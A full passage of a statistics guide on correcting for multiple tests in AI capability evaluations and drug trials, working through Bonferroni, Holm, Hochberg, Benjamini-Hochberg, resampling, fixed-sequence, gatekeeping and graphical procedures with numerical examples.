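Sorting the tests doesn't settle which ones to correct together, and much can depend on that choice. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that moving the formatting instruction changed how often two small models gave in on the same 36 questions. Qwen2.5-3B gave in more often, by 19.0 points, and Qwen3-4B less often, by 7.8 points. The p-value for the difference between the two models is 0.0059.

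They applied Holm's correction, which goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with alpha divided by the number of tests still left. They did so for three different families, with an alpha of 0.05:

| Family | Number of tests | Threshold for this effect | Does p = 0.0059 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison in the paper | 41 | 0.0021 | No |
| The instruction-position experiment | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
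| Primary hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |

A second test, of whether Qwen2.5-3B gives in less when the objection comes before its answer than when it comes after, has a p-value of 0.0162. It also fails in the family of 41 tests and passes in the family of six.

Gupta and colleagues adopt the narrowest family. They argue that the widest, with 41 tests, penalises a hypothesis for being replicated and gives checks on the method the same weight as the main claims. This objection is reasonable, but the effect also fails correction across the 13 tests from its own experiment, although some of those are controls too. They also argue that the narrow family matches the paper's claims. This argument is sound only if they chose those claims before seeing the results, since researchers may otherwise turn an effect into a main claim because it was significant.

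The family of six also omits one of the five timing comparisons, and that comparison was not significant. If it were included, both disputed results would still pass, the second one barely (0.0162 against a threshold of 0.0167).

The disputed effect passes as long as no more than seven tests in its family have larger p-values. In the family of 41, 23 tests do, so it fails there. Where the family's boundary is drawn therefore matters most for moderately strong evidence. The paper's main finding is that models give in much more often when the objection names a specific answer. That finding passes on all three multiple-choice models, even in the widest family.

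Singh and colleagues group tests by the claims they support. Their primary family has 16 tests, from two models, four sets of questions and two computing setups. Seven are significant before Holm's correction and six after it. A separate family holds 24 tests that recompute the main result with one measurement left out. There is a good case for keeping these tests separate, because they recheck a claim that the primary family has already tested and give it no extra chance to succeed. Where the boundary falls matters little here, because the largest of the four main p-values is 0.00019, which would be significant even if alpha were divided by 250.

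The result that lost significance came from a control, a set of arithmetic questions too simple to need step-by-step reasoning. A clearly positive score there would suggest that the method detects something other than reasoning. The correction therefore removed a warning, but probably a false one. Eight independent control tests would produce at least one false positive in that direction 18% of the time, and the result didn't recur on the second computing setup. Singh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the correction doesn't show that the control's true score is zero.

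### Drawing the boundary in advance

An evaluator can decide which tests belong in the family before any results exist by writing the intended claim as a single sentence. A planned test belongs if a positive result on it alone would be enough to assert that claim. For an alarm, the family consists of every task that could raise the alarm by itself.

The same question usually determines how to treat repeated runs. If success in either of two runs would be enough, both count as separate tests, because the second is another chance to support the claim. If the plan requires both to succeed, the "all" rule applies and alpha needs no correction. If the second run only checks a success in the first and cannot replace a failure, it can stay outside the family. Different prompts, model versions and subsets of items also count as separate tests whenever the evaluator could choose the most favourable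 one afterwards.

Controls stay outside the family of tests that supports the claim, but the plan should state which control results would make the main finding unreliable. Otherwise, evaluators can dismiss an unfavorable control result as merely diagnostic.

A short list of primary tests makes the correction milder, which gives developers a reason to call most tasks exploratory, but exploratory tasks can't support a claim or raise an alarm. Adding primary tasks that almost no model would fail makes the correction stricter, so a real alarm is harder to raise. The plan should list every task by name and give a reason for its level, so that readers can check whether any task changed level after the results came in. An exploratory task with a striking result can become primary in the next evaluation, using new items.

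Evaluators can report how the verdict changes under other reasonable families of tests, as Gupta and colleagues did. If it changes, readers should know that the evidence is borderline, but the family in the plan still determines the decision.

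## Correcting when any one positive result would count

Once an evaluator has fixed the family, a correction determines how small each p-value must be to flag a task. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on six tasks, A to F. Each null hypothesis is that the model is not above the danger line on that task, and rejecting any one of the six raises an alarm. The p-values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.013, 0.016, 0.030 and 0.20, and alpha is 0.05. Without a correction, the evaluator would flag five tasks, but a model exactly on the line in all six would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the tests are independent. Standard corrections flag between zero and five of these tasks, because they control different error rates and make different assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

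### Fixed shares of alpha

With m tests, Bonferroni's method rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most alpha/m. The threshold here is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so the evaluator flags only task A.

The shares of alpha can be unequal. In an FDA example, four endpoints have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so an alpha of 0.05 is split into thresholds of 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. A company can give more weight to an endpoint that matters more or is more likely to succeed, but it has to fix the weights when it designs the trial.

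Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on each other. It is stricter than necessary when some null hypotheses are false, because only true ones can produce type I errors. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves that the family-wise error rate is at most alpha times the share of null hypotheses that are true. If alpha is 5% and half of the null hypotheses are false, the limit is 2.5%.

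For independent tests, Šidák's method gives the exact threshold:

1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/m)

For six tests at an alpha of 0.05, the Šidák threshold is 0.0085 and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083. At this alpha, the Šidák threshold is never more than 2.6% higher, however many tests there are.

The FDA also describes a version with unequal shares, the prospective alpha allocation scheme. The company chooses a separate alpha for each endpoint so that:

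(1 − alpha₁) × (1 − alpha₂) × … × (1 − alphaₘ) = 1 − alpha

If the first two of three endpoints are assigned alphas of 0.03 and 0.01, the third gets 1 − 0.95/(0.97 × 0.99), or 0.0107, compared with 0.01 under Bonferroni's method. The scheme is valid when the endpoints are independent or positively correlated, but negative correlation can push the error rate above alpha. This assumption about correlation is hard to check, and such a small gain rarely justifies relying on it.

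With many tests, all of these methods greatly reduce power. In the earlier example of 200 tasks with 100 items each, the correction lowers the one-sided alpha from 0.025 to 0.000125 per task, which raises the number of successes needed for a flag from 61 to 69. If the model's true success rate on a task is 65%, the chance of flagging that task falls from 83% to 23%. Restoring the lost power would take about 240 items per task, which is only about 2.4 times as many even though alpha is 200 times stricter.

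### Thresholds that depend on the other results

Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each rejection, comparing the smallest p-value with alpha/m, the next with alpha/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and does not reject that null hypothesis or any after it.

Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds but starts at the other end:

1. Compare the largest p-value with alpha. If it is at most alpha, reject every null hypothesis.
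2. Otherwise compare the next largest with alpha/2, then the next with alpha/3, and so on.
3. At the first p-value that meets its threshold, reject its null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

The table gives the thresholds for the six tasks, including those of the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate.

| Task | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini-Hochberg |
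|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.013 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.016 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Flagged | | A | Holm: A and B; Hochberg: A to D | A to E |

Holm's method starts from the smallest p-value. It flags A and B, then stops at C because 0.013 is above the threshold of 0.0125, so it never reaches D, whose p-value is below its threshold. Hochberg's method starts from the largest p-value. F and E are above their thresholds and D is below, so the method flags A to D, including C. Statisticians call Holm's method step-down and Hochberg's step-up. The names make more sense for test statistics, since the largest statistic has the smallest p-value, so Holm's method moves down from the largest statistic and Hochberg's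 moves up from the smallest.

Like Bonferroni's method, Holm's is valid under any dependence between the tests. It rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects, but sometimes no others. When Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices in Ames, Iowa, both methods rejected the same 36 null hypotheses. Holm's rejected no more because those 36 rejections raised its threshold only from 0.05/279 to 0.05/243.

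If a flag on any single task raises the alarm, Holm's method raises it only when Bonferroni's would, because both start by comparing the smallest p-value with the same threshold. Holm's method can only flag additional tasks once the alarm has been raised. Hochberg's method can raise an alarm when the other two would not. If all six p-values were 0.04, it would flag every task, while Holm's would flag none.

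This extra sensitivity relies on an assumption about how the tests are related. With two true null hypotheses and an alpha of 0.05, Hochberg's method makes an error if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. For independent tests, the chance of this is exactly 5%. But suppose the two p-values are never both below 0.025, and whenever one is between 0.025 and 0.05, so is the other. The chance is then 7.5%. According to the FDA, simulations indicate that the method usually controls the error rate for positively correlated endpoints, but this is not guaranteed, and the method fails for some negatively correlated ones.

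### Why Holm's method works

The closed testing principle is a general way to build methods that control the family-wise error rate. For every subset of the null hypotheses in the family, the statistician tests, at level alpha, the hypothesis that all of them are true. The statistician then rejects an individual null hypothesis only if the test of every subset containing it led to a rejection.

To see why this works, let T be the set of all true null hypotheses. T is one of the subsets, so the statistician can't reject any member of T without also rejecting the joint null hypothesis for T. That joint hypothesis is true and is tested at level alpha, so the probability of wrongly rejecting any member of T is at most alpha. This holds whichever null hypotheses are true, so the control is strong. The 63 tests, one for each nonempty subset of the six tasks, need no further correction, because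 any false individual claim requires rejecting the joint hypothesis for T.

Holm's method is closed testing with Bonferroni's method applied to each subset. A subset of size s passes if its smallest p-value is at most alpha/s. Most of the 63 subsets need no separate check:

- Every subset that contains A passes, because 0.004 is below even 0.05/6.
- For B, the hardest remaining subset is B to F. Its threshold is 0.05/5, or 0.01, and 0.009 passes.
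- For C, the hardest remaining subset is C to F. Its threshold is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and 0.013 fails.

D, E and F also belong to the subset that fails, so Holm's method has to stop at C even though D meets its own threshold.

Using a more sensitive test for each subset makes closed testing more powerful. Simes's test rejects a subset of size s if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest p-value in it is at most i × alpha/s. The subset C to F is now rejected, because its second smallest p-value, 0.016, is below 2 × 0.05/4, or 0.025. Closed testing with Simes's test, known as Hommel's method, flags A to D. Hochberg's method is simpler and never flags more than Hommel's. Simes's test is not valid under every form of dependence between p-values, but Hemerik notes that it is quite hard to find one where it fails.

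Closed testing can also skip sets of null hypotheses that can't all be true together. Suppose an evaluator compares three models, X, Y and Z, in pairs. If X and Y differ, Z can't equal both, so at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. After one rejection, Shaffer's procedure therefore tests the next pair at the full alpha, while Holm's method would use alpha/2.

### Controlling the share of false findings

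Benjamini and Hochberg published their method for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × alpha/m.
3. Reject the i null hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

In the example, the fifth p-value, 0.030, is below 5 × 0.05/6, or 0.0417, so the method flags A to E.

The false discovery rate is at most alpha if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 version works under any dependence. It divides alpha by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests. It would flag nothing here, since even A's p-value of 0.004 is above the new threshold of 0.0034. An evaluator who can't assume anything about dependence would do better with Holm's method in this case, because any method that controls the family-wise error rate also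 controls the false discovery rate.

If all the null hypotheses are true, every positive is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg method therefore gives weak control of the family-wise error rate, but not strong control. Suppose a model is far above the danger line on 100 tasks and exactly on it in another 100. At an alpha of 0.05, the expected share of flags that are false is 2.5%, but the method falsely flags between two and three tasks on average, and the chance of at least one false flag is over 90%.

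*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) extends closed testing to this error rate. Goeman (2026) builds on that work in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, deriving a method that never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Benjamini-Hochberg and is valid under the same positive dependence assumption. On a data set with 4,289 tests, the new method made 801 discoveries at an alpha of 0.05, compared with 767 for Benjamini-Hochberg.

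Goeman's example shows how lenient this kind of control can be. The seven p-values are about 0.014, 0.014, 0.029, 0.029, 0.050, 0.094 and 0.100. At an alpha of 0.05, the Benjamini-Hochberg method rejects two null hypotheses, and one version of the new approach rejects six. The sixth has a p-value of 0.094, which would not be significant even in a single test.

### What each answer entitles an evaluator to claim

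Holm's method lets the evaluator claim that the model is above the danger line on A and B. The method has at most a 5% chance of producing any false claim, whatever the dependence between the tasks. Bonferroni's method supports the claim only for A. Hochberg's method supports it for A, B, C and D if its assumption about dependence holds, which is reasonable when each task has its own items and the tests are close to independent.

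The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers the list of flags as a whole. The evaluator can say that A to E come from a procedure whose lists contain at most 5% false flags on average, but can't conclude from this that the model is above the line on E. The guarantee also doesn't apply to part of a list. In the 200-task example, suppose the 100 tasks with real danger are all in cyber and the other 100 are all in biology. The whole list would be very reliable, but every biology flag on it would be false. The method is therefore suitable for choosing which tasks to investigate further, but not for deciding which safeguards a developer must build.

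Evaluators often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare with alpha. An adjusted p-value is the smallest alpha at which the method would reject the null hypothesis. For task C it is 0.078 with Bonferroni's method, 0.052 with Holm's, 0.048 with Hochberg's and 0.024 with Benjamini-Hochberg. Hemerik warns that alpha must still be chosen independently of the data. An adjusted p-value also depends on the other results in the family, so it has no meaning outside that family.

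Holm's method is more powerful than Bonferroni's, but Bonferroni's extends easily to confidence intervals. If an evaluator calculates six intervals, each at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/6, the chance that all six contain the true values is at least 95%. Most stepwise methods have no such simple counterpart. The FDA adds that a company may choose Bonferroni's method for its primary endpoints to keep more power for the secondary ones.

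### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. When the tests are strongly and positively correlated, the methods' true error rate is well below alpha, so they lose power unnecessarily. Resampling methods instead estimate the dependence from the data.

Suppose several models answer the same items and an evaluator compares every pair. The max-T method works as follows:

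1. Calculate a test statistic for each pair, such as the difference in average score divided by its standard error.
2. Shift the scores so that all models have the same average, which makes every null hypothesis true in the shifted data.
3. Draw a new sample of items at random with replacement, keeping all the models' scores on an item together.
4. Recalculate every statistic and record only the largest.
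5. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
6. Reject the null hypothesis for each pair whose original statistic is above that value.

If the tests are nearly copies of one another, the largest statistic is barely larger than the rest, so the threshold is hardly stricter than for a single test. The threshold is close to Šidák's if the tests are independent.

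The Romano-Wolf method adds Holm's idea of testing in rounds. After each round, it removes the null hypotheses it has rejected and calculates a new, lower threshold for the rest. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes this as building a joint confidence region for the remaining effects at each step, until none of them can be distinguished from zero.

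The older Westfall-Young method can shuffle scores between models within each item instead of drawing new samples. To simplify the computation, it assumes that the joint behaviour of the tests of true null hypotheses doesn't depend on whether the other null hypotheses are true. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) explains that the Romano-Wolf method doesn't make this assumption.

Suppose the six p-values come from one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Using that correlation raises the first threshold from 0.0083 to 0.011, so A and B pass at once. The threshold then rises to 0.015 for C, 0.020 for D and 0.027 for E. E fails, so the procedure stops. It flags four tasks, as Hochberg's method does, but Hochberg's method doesn't use the actual correlation.

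In practice, the correlation has to be estimated from the data, and the estimate is unreliable in small samples. The FDA cautions that resampling usually needs large trials, that its assumptions are hard to verify, and that the error rate can rise if the data's distribution has a different shape in the two treatment groups.

Resampling also helps only when the test results are correlated, so it suits comparisons of several models, prompts or scoring rules on the same items. If a developer tests one model on 200 tasks with separate items, the results are almost uncorrelated, and Holm's or Hochberg's method loses little power compared with resampling.

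### Comparing several models on the same questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, so if the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at an alpha of 0.05 would be about 26%. The rate over 2,000 simulations was lower, at 19%, because pairs that share a model have correlated results, but this was still almost four times alpha. Bonferroni's method reduced it to 4.2%.

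Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without correction, and three still did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

A second analysis, which modelled the subjects and questions explicitly, confirmed only two of those three differences. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a sign of how fragile a borderline ranking can be. However, Holm's method would have confirmed all three, because after rejecting two null hypotheses it would compare 0.0034 with 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

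Software can make it harder to leave comparisons out of the correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, tests every pair of models and applies Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the pairs, including those the user might not have reported.

### Eleven strategies in small AI evaluations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used a much larger simulation to choose the default methods for evalstats, another Python package. The simulation compared eleven ways of handling p-values, including no correction, when 3, 5, 10 or 20 groups (such as models or prompts) share the same items, which gives up to 190 pairs of groups.

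The scores were pass or fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. The simulated data included very low and very high pass rates, skewed scores and varying correlation between groups. Sample sizes ranged from 15 to 1,000 items, with 500 simulations for each combination of settings. Arawjo also drew small samples from real pass-or-fail benchmark results for three or five models.

Power here means the chance of finding the best group significantly different from every other group. This is demanding, so the figures are low. They are averages over all the simulated settings, at an alpha of 0.05:

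| Method | False positives, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | False positives, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
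| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

The false positive rates come from simulations with no real differences between groups, which is why the Benjamini-Hochberg method appears to keep the family-wise error rate below 5%. That error rate could be much higher if some differences were real. Arawjo includes the method only for reference.

Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. On the real benchmark samples, the Romano-Wolf method produced false positives 7.8% of the time with ten items and 2.5% with 30. The case for it is weaker than the recommendation suggests, because although its error rate is closer to the permitted 5%, its average power is no better than that of Shaffer's procedure, which is simpler and hardly ever exceeds the limit. Even the gap between Bonferroni's method and the best alternative that controls the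 family-wise error rate is only about two percentage points, and adding items would usually help more than using a better correction.

If any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, however, Arawjo advises using Shaffer's procedure for all comparisons, because the Romano-Wolf method can then produce too many false positives. Harmful responses are often that rare in safety tests. A model that responds harmfully to 2% of prompts will give fewer than five harmful responses to 100 prompts about 95% of the time.

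Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction for confidence intervals that must all be correct at once when there are fewer than 100 items. In simulations with 15 pass-or-fail items, the Šidák intervals all contained the true differences 99.5% of the time, compared with 78% for max-T.

### Errors that a correction cannot repair

All of these corrections assume that each p-value is valid. A common reason it may not be is clustering, as when several questions are about the same passage. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard error of a model's score averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

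Strict thresholds make this problem worse. If the standard error is too small by a factor of 1.4, a one-sided test at 0.025 has a true error rate of about 8%. In the 200-task example, a test at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.000125 would have a true error rate of about 0.45% per task. For a model exactly on the danger line in every task, the chance of at least one false alarm would then be about 59% instead of 2.5%. *evalci* avoids the problem by resampling whole clusters instead of individual questions.

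Automated graders can produce even more false positives. Arawjo took real datasets of items scored by several language models and compared groups that different models had graded, a deliberately hard case. An ordinary paired t-test on the raw scores found a false difference 79% of the time. Correcting for the graders' bias, estimated from human ratings of a random sample of the items, reduced the rate to 5%.

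## Testing in a fixed order, through gates and by graph

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods give every endpoint some alpha from the start. A company that cares more about one endpoint than another, or that wants to make a second claim only if the first succeeds, can instead put its tests in order before the trial. The order limits what the company may claim, but it lets many of the tests use a larger alpha.

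### A fixed sequence

In the fixed-sequence method, the company lists its endpoints in advance and tests the first at the full alpha, say 0.05. If that test succeeds, it tests the second at 0.05, then the third, and so on. After the first failure, it tests no further endpoints. The FDA says that companies often rank endpoints by clinical relevance or by likelihood of success.

The stopping rule makes it safe to test ten endpoints at 0.05 each without a correction. The drug has a real effect on every endpoint before the first true null hypothesis on the list, so any claims about those endpoints are correct. The company can make a false claim only if it rejects that null hypothesis, because otherwise it stops there. The chance of rejecting it is at most 0.05. False claims further down the list don't raise the family-wise error rate, because they occur only in trials that already contain a false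 claim.

The argument holds regardless of how the endpoints depend on each other. *Sequential Rejection Principle* (2012) states the general rule behind it: a method that rejects null hypotheses step by step needs to control the error at each step only in cases where all earlier rejections were correct.

However, one early failure rules out claims on all later endpoints. In an example from the FDA, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The company cannot claim an effect on the second, although Bonferroni's method would have allowed it, with a threshold of 0.025. If the company could skip the failed endpoint, it would again have two chances of success.

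The FDA's 2017 draft of the guidance shows how much depends on the order. A trial has three endpoints, with p-values of 0.045 for A, 0.016 for B and 0.065 for C:

| Plan | Effects the company can claim |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 0.0167 for each endpoint | B |
| Fixed sequence A, B, C | A and B |
| Fixed sequence B, A, C | A and B |
| Fixed sequence C, B, A | None |

Long sequences also lose power even if the drug works on every endpoint. Suppose five independent endpoints each have 80% power at a two-sided alpha of 0.05. The company has an 80% chance of claiming the first, 64% for the second and only 33% for the fifth, because it can claim the fifth only if all five tests succeed. With Bonferroni's method, the chance is 59% for each. The fixed sequence is better for the first two endpoints and worse for the other three, and on average it yields slightly fewer claims (2.7 against 2.9). A fixed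 sequence is therefore best for short lists with a clear first choice. The FDA warns that companies often can't know the best order in advance.

Some claims have a natural order. A company may want to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than an established one, and then that it is better. A drug that is better cannot also be unacceptably worse, so the company can run both tests at the full alpha in that order. Studies of AI misuse could use the same reasoning to avoid choosing a margin after the fact. Researchers could test whether AI help multiplies novices' success rate by less than five, then by less than three, then by less than two. The imaginary trial described earlier, whose confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 3.3, would pass the first step and fail the second.

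A fixed sequence is a poor way to raise alarms because a negative result on a biology task would rule out an alarm on any cyber task listed after it.

### Keeping some alpha in reserve

The fallback method lets testing continue after an endpoint fails. The company still fixes an order, but divides alpha among the endpoints in advance. It tests each endpoint with that endpoint's own share, plus the alpha from the previous endpoint if that one succeeded.

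The FDA's draft gives the example of a heart trial large enough to detect a change in exercise capacity but probably too small to detect a change in deaths. The company assigns 0.04 to exercise capacity and 0.01 to mortality. If exercise capacity improves significantly at 0.04, the company tests mortality at 0.05. If not, it tests mortality at 0.01.

The family-wise error rate stays at or below 0.05 in every case:

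- If the drug affects neither endpoint, a false claim about exercise has a probability of at most 0.04. A false claim about mortality after exercise has failed adds at most 0.01.
- If the drug improves only exercise, the only possible false claim is about mortality, and the company never tests that above 0.05.
- If the drug improves only survival, the only possible false claim is about exercise, which the company tests at 0.04.

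The reserve reduces power only slightly. An exercise test with 80% power at 0.05 still has 77% at 0.04. In exchange, the company can claim an unexpectedly strong effect on survival even if exercise capacity doesn't improve.

### Gates between families

Gatekeeping applies the same idea to whole families of tests. The company tests its primary family first and moves on to the secondary family only if the primary results meet a condition set in advance. This lets it use all of its alpha on the primary endpoints instead of saving some for the secondary ones. In a drug trial, the gate restricts only which claims the company can make, because the researchers measure every endpoint anyway. An AI developer could also use a gate to avoid running later tests.

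A serial gate allows secondary tests only if every primary endpoint succeeds, so it suits co-primary endpoints. If a migraine drug passes at 0.05 on both pain and the most bothersome other symptom, the company can test its secondary endpoints with a total alpha of 0.05, using any method that controls the family-wise error rate among them, such as Holm's or another fixed sequence. If either primary test fails, the company can make no secondary claims.

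A parallel gate opens if at least one primary endpoint succeeds. The amount of alpha that passes through then depends on which ones did. In an example from the FDA's draft, the company tests primary endpoints A and B by Bonferroni's method with unequal shares, and secondary endpoints C, D and E by Holm's method:

| Endpoint | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (primary) | 0.035 | 0.04 | Succeeds and passes on 0.04 |
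| B (primary) | 0.055 | 0.01 | Fails and passes on nothing |
| C (secondary) | 0.011 | 0.04/3 = 0.0133 | Succeeds |
| E (secondary) | 0.019 | 0.04/2 = 0.02 | Succeeds |
| D (secondary) | 0.045 | 0.04 | Fails |

If the company treats the secondary family as separate and gives it a fresh 0.05, the overall chance of at least one false claim can exceed 5%. Suppose the drug works strongly on A and on nothing else, so the gate almost always opens. The company can then make a false claim about B with probability 0.01 and at least one false secondary claim with probability up to 0.05, so the overall chance can approach 6%. With equal shares for A and B, it can exceed 7%.

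### Why ordinary Holm cannot guard a parallel gate

Holm's method is more powerful than Bonferroni's within the primary family, so a company might prefer it there. But it leaves no alpha for the next family unless every primary endpoint succeeds.

Suppose a trial has two primary endpoints, A and B, and one secondary endpoint, C, and the drug works only on A. After rejecting the null hypothesis for A, Holm's method tests B at the full 0.05, so the chance of a false claim about B is already 5%. If the company also tested C at 0.025 whenever B failed, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 7% for independent endpoints. Bonferroni's method keeps B at 0.025 even after A succeeds, which leaves 0.025 for C.

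A parallel gate therefore needs a separable method, one whose probability of a type I error stays below alpha whenever at least one null hypothesis in the family is false. Bonferroni's method is separable, but Holm's is not. The company can pass on the difference between alpha and the highest error rate the method could have on the endpoints that failed.

The truncated Holm method is a compromise between them. The company chooses a fraction f between 0 and 1 in advance. Each threshold is f times Holm's threshold plus (1 − f) times Bonferroni's. For three primary endpoints, an alpha of 0.05 and f = 1/2, the second threshold is:

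½ × 0.05/2 + ½ × 0.05/3 = 0.0208

The FDA's draft works through this case, and the table adds the two parent methods for comparison:

| | Bonferroni | Truncated Holm, f = 1/2 | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the smallest p-value | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Threshold for the second smallest | 0.0167 | 0.0208 | 0.0250 |
| Threshold for the largest | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0500 |
| Alpha passed on after one success | 0.0167 | 0.0083 | 0 |
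| Alpha passed on after two successes | 0.0333 | 0.0167 | 0 |
| Alpha passed on after three successes | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

A larger f makes later primary claims easier but leaves less alpha for the secondary family. If one of three primary tests succeeds, f = 1/2 passes on only 0.0083, which is very little for a secondary family with several endpoints. A company that cares a lot about its secondary endpoints may do better with plain Bonferroni.

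### Drawing the plan as a graph

Plans become hard to follow when one success leads to several further tests. Suppose a company compares its drug with an established one on two endpoints. After showing that its drug is not unacceptably worse on the first endpoint, the company wants to test both whether the drug is better on that endpoint and whether it is not unacceptably worse on the second. Both of these null hypotheses could be true, so testing each at 0.05 would give two chances of a false claim. The FDA advises splitting alpha between the tests wherever the path branches.

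In 2009, Frank Bretz and colleagues published a way to draw such plans in *A graphical approach to sequentially rejective multiple test procedures*. Each null hypothesis is a node labeled with an amount of alpha, and these amounts add up to the total alpha. Arrows connect the nodes. Each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1, the fraction of the starting node's alpha that moves to the node it points to if the company rejects the starting node's null hypothesis. The weights on the arrows leaving a node add up to at most 1.

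The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find a null hypothesis whose p-value is at or below the alpha on its node. If there is none, stop.
2. Reject it and remove its node.
3. Send its alpha along its arrows to the nodes that remain.
4. Update the weights on the remaining arrows.

As a graph, the fixed sequence starts with all the alpha on the first node and none on the others, and an arrow with weight 1 leads from each node to the next. Holm's method for two endpoints starts with 0.025 on each node and has an arrow with weight 1 from each node to the other. The fallback method has the same chain of arrows as the fixed sequence but starts with some alpha on every node.

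Write αᵢ for the alpha on node i, and g(i,k) for the weight on the arrow from node i to node k. When the company rejects the null hypothesis at node j, each remaining node i gets:

new αᵢ = αᵢ + αⱼ × g(j,i)

The new weight on each remaining arrow is:

new g(i,k) = [g(i,k) + g(i,j) × g(j,k)] / [1 − g(i,j) × g(j,i)]

The numerator adds the weight of the direct route from i to k to the weight of the old route through j. The denominator accounts for alpha that would have gone from i to j and straight back to i. A node can't pass alpha to itself, so dividing by the denominator scales up i's other routes to compensate. If i and j sent all their alpha to each other, the denominator is zero, and the company sets the new weight to zero because i has no other route.

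The proof that the whole procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below alpha combines the fixed-sequence argument with Bonferroni's. If the company rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one, the remaining graph would contain only true null hypotheses, and their alphas would add up to at most 0.05. Until the company makes its first mistake, no true null hypothesis can have more alpha than it would have in that graph. The first mistake therefore requires at least one true null hypothesis to have a p-value at or below its alpha in that graph, and the probability of that is at most the sum of those alphas. The argument holds however the tests are correlated, provided the company fixes every number on the graph before seeing the data.

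### A graph worked through

Take a trial with two primary null hypotheses, H1 and H2, and a secondary one for each, H3 and H4. H1 starts with an alpha of 0.04 and H2 with 0.01, while H3 and H4 start with none. The arrows are:

- H1 sends half of its alpha to H2 and half to H3.
- H2 sends half to H1 and half to H4.
- H3 and H4 send everything to each other.

The p-values are 0.03 for H1, 0.02 for H2, 0.015 for H3 and 0.20 for H4.

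**Step 1.** H1 has a p-value of 0.03, below its alpha of 0.04, so the company rejects it. (It couldn't have started with H2, whose p-value of 0.02 is above its alpha of 0.01.) H2 now has an alpha of 0.01 + 0.04 × ½ = 0.03, and H3 has 0 + 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. H4 still has none.

Removing H1 also changes the arrows from H2. Before, half of H2's alpha would have gone to H1, and H1 would have sent half of that back to H2 and half to H3. The new weights are:

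- from H2 to H3: (0 + ½ × ½) / (1 − ½ × ½) = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3
- from H2 to H4: (½ + ½ × 0) / (1 − ½ × ½) = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3

The arrows between H3 and H4 don't change, because neither node had an arrow to H1.

**Step 2.** The p-value for H2 is 0.02, below its new alpha of 0.03, so the company rejects H2. The alpha for H3 rises to 0.02 + 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.03, and the alpha for H4 rises to 0 + 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02.

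**Step 3.** The p-value for H3 is 0.015, which is below 0.03. The company rejects H3 and moves all of H3's alpha to H4, which now has 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

**Step 4.** The p-value for H4 is 0.20, which is above 0.05, so the procedure ends.

| Alpha on each node | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| After rejecting H1 | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| After rejecting H2 | – | – | 0.03 | 0.02 |
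| After rejecting H3 | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.20 |

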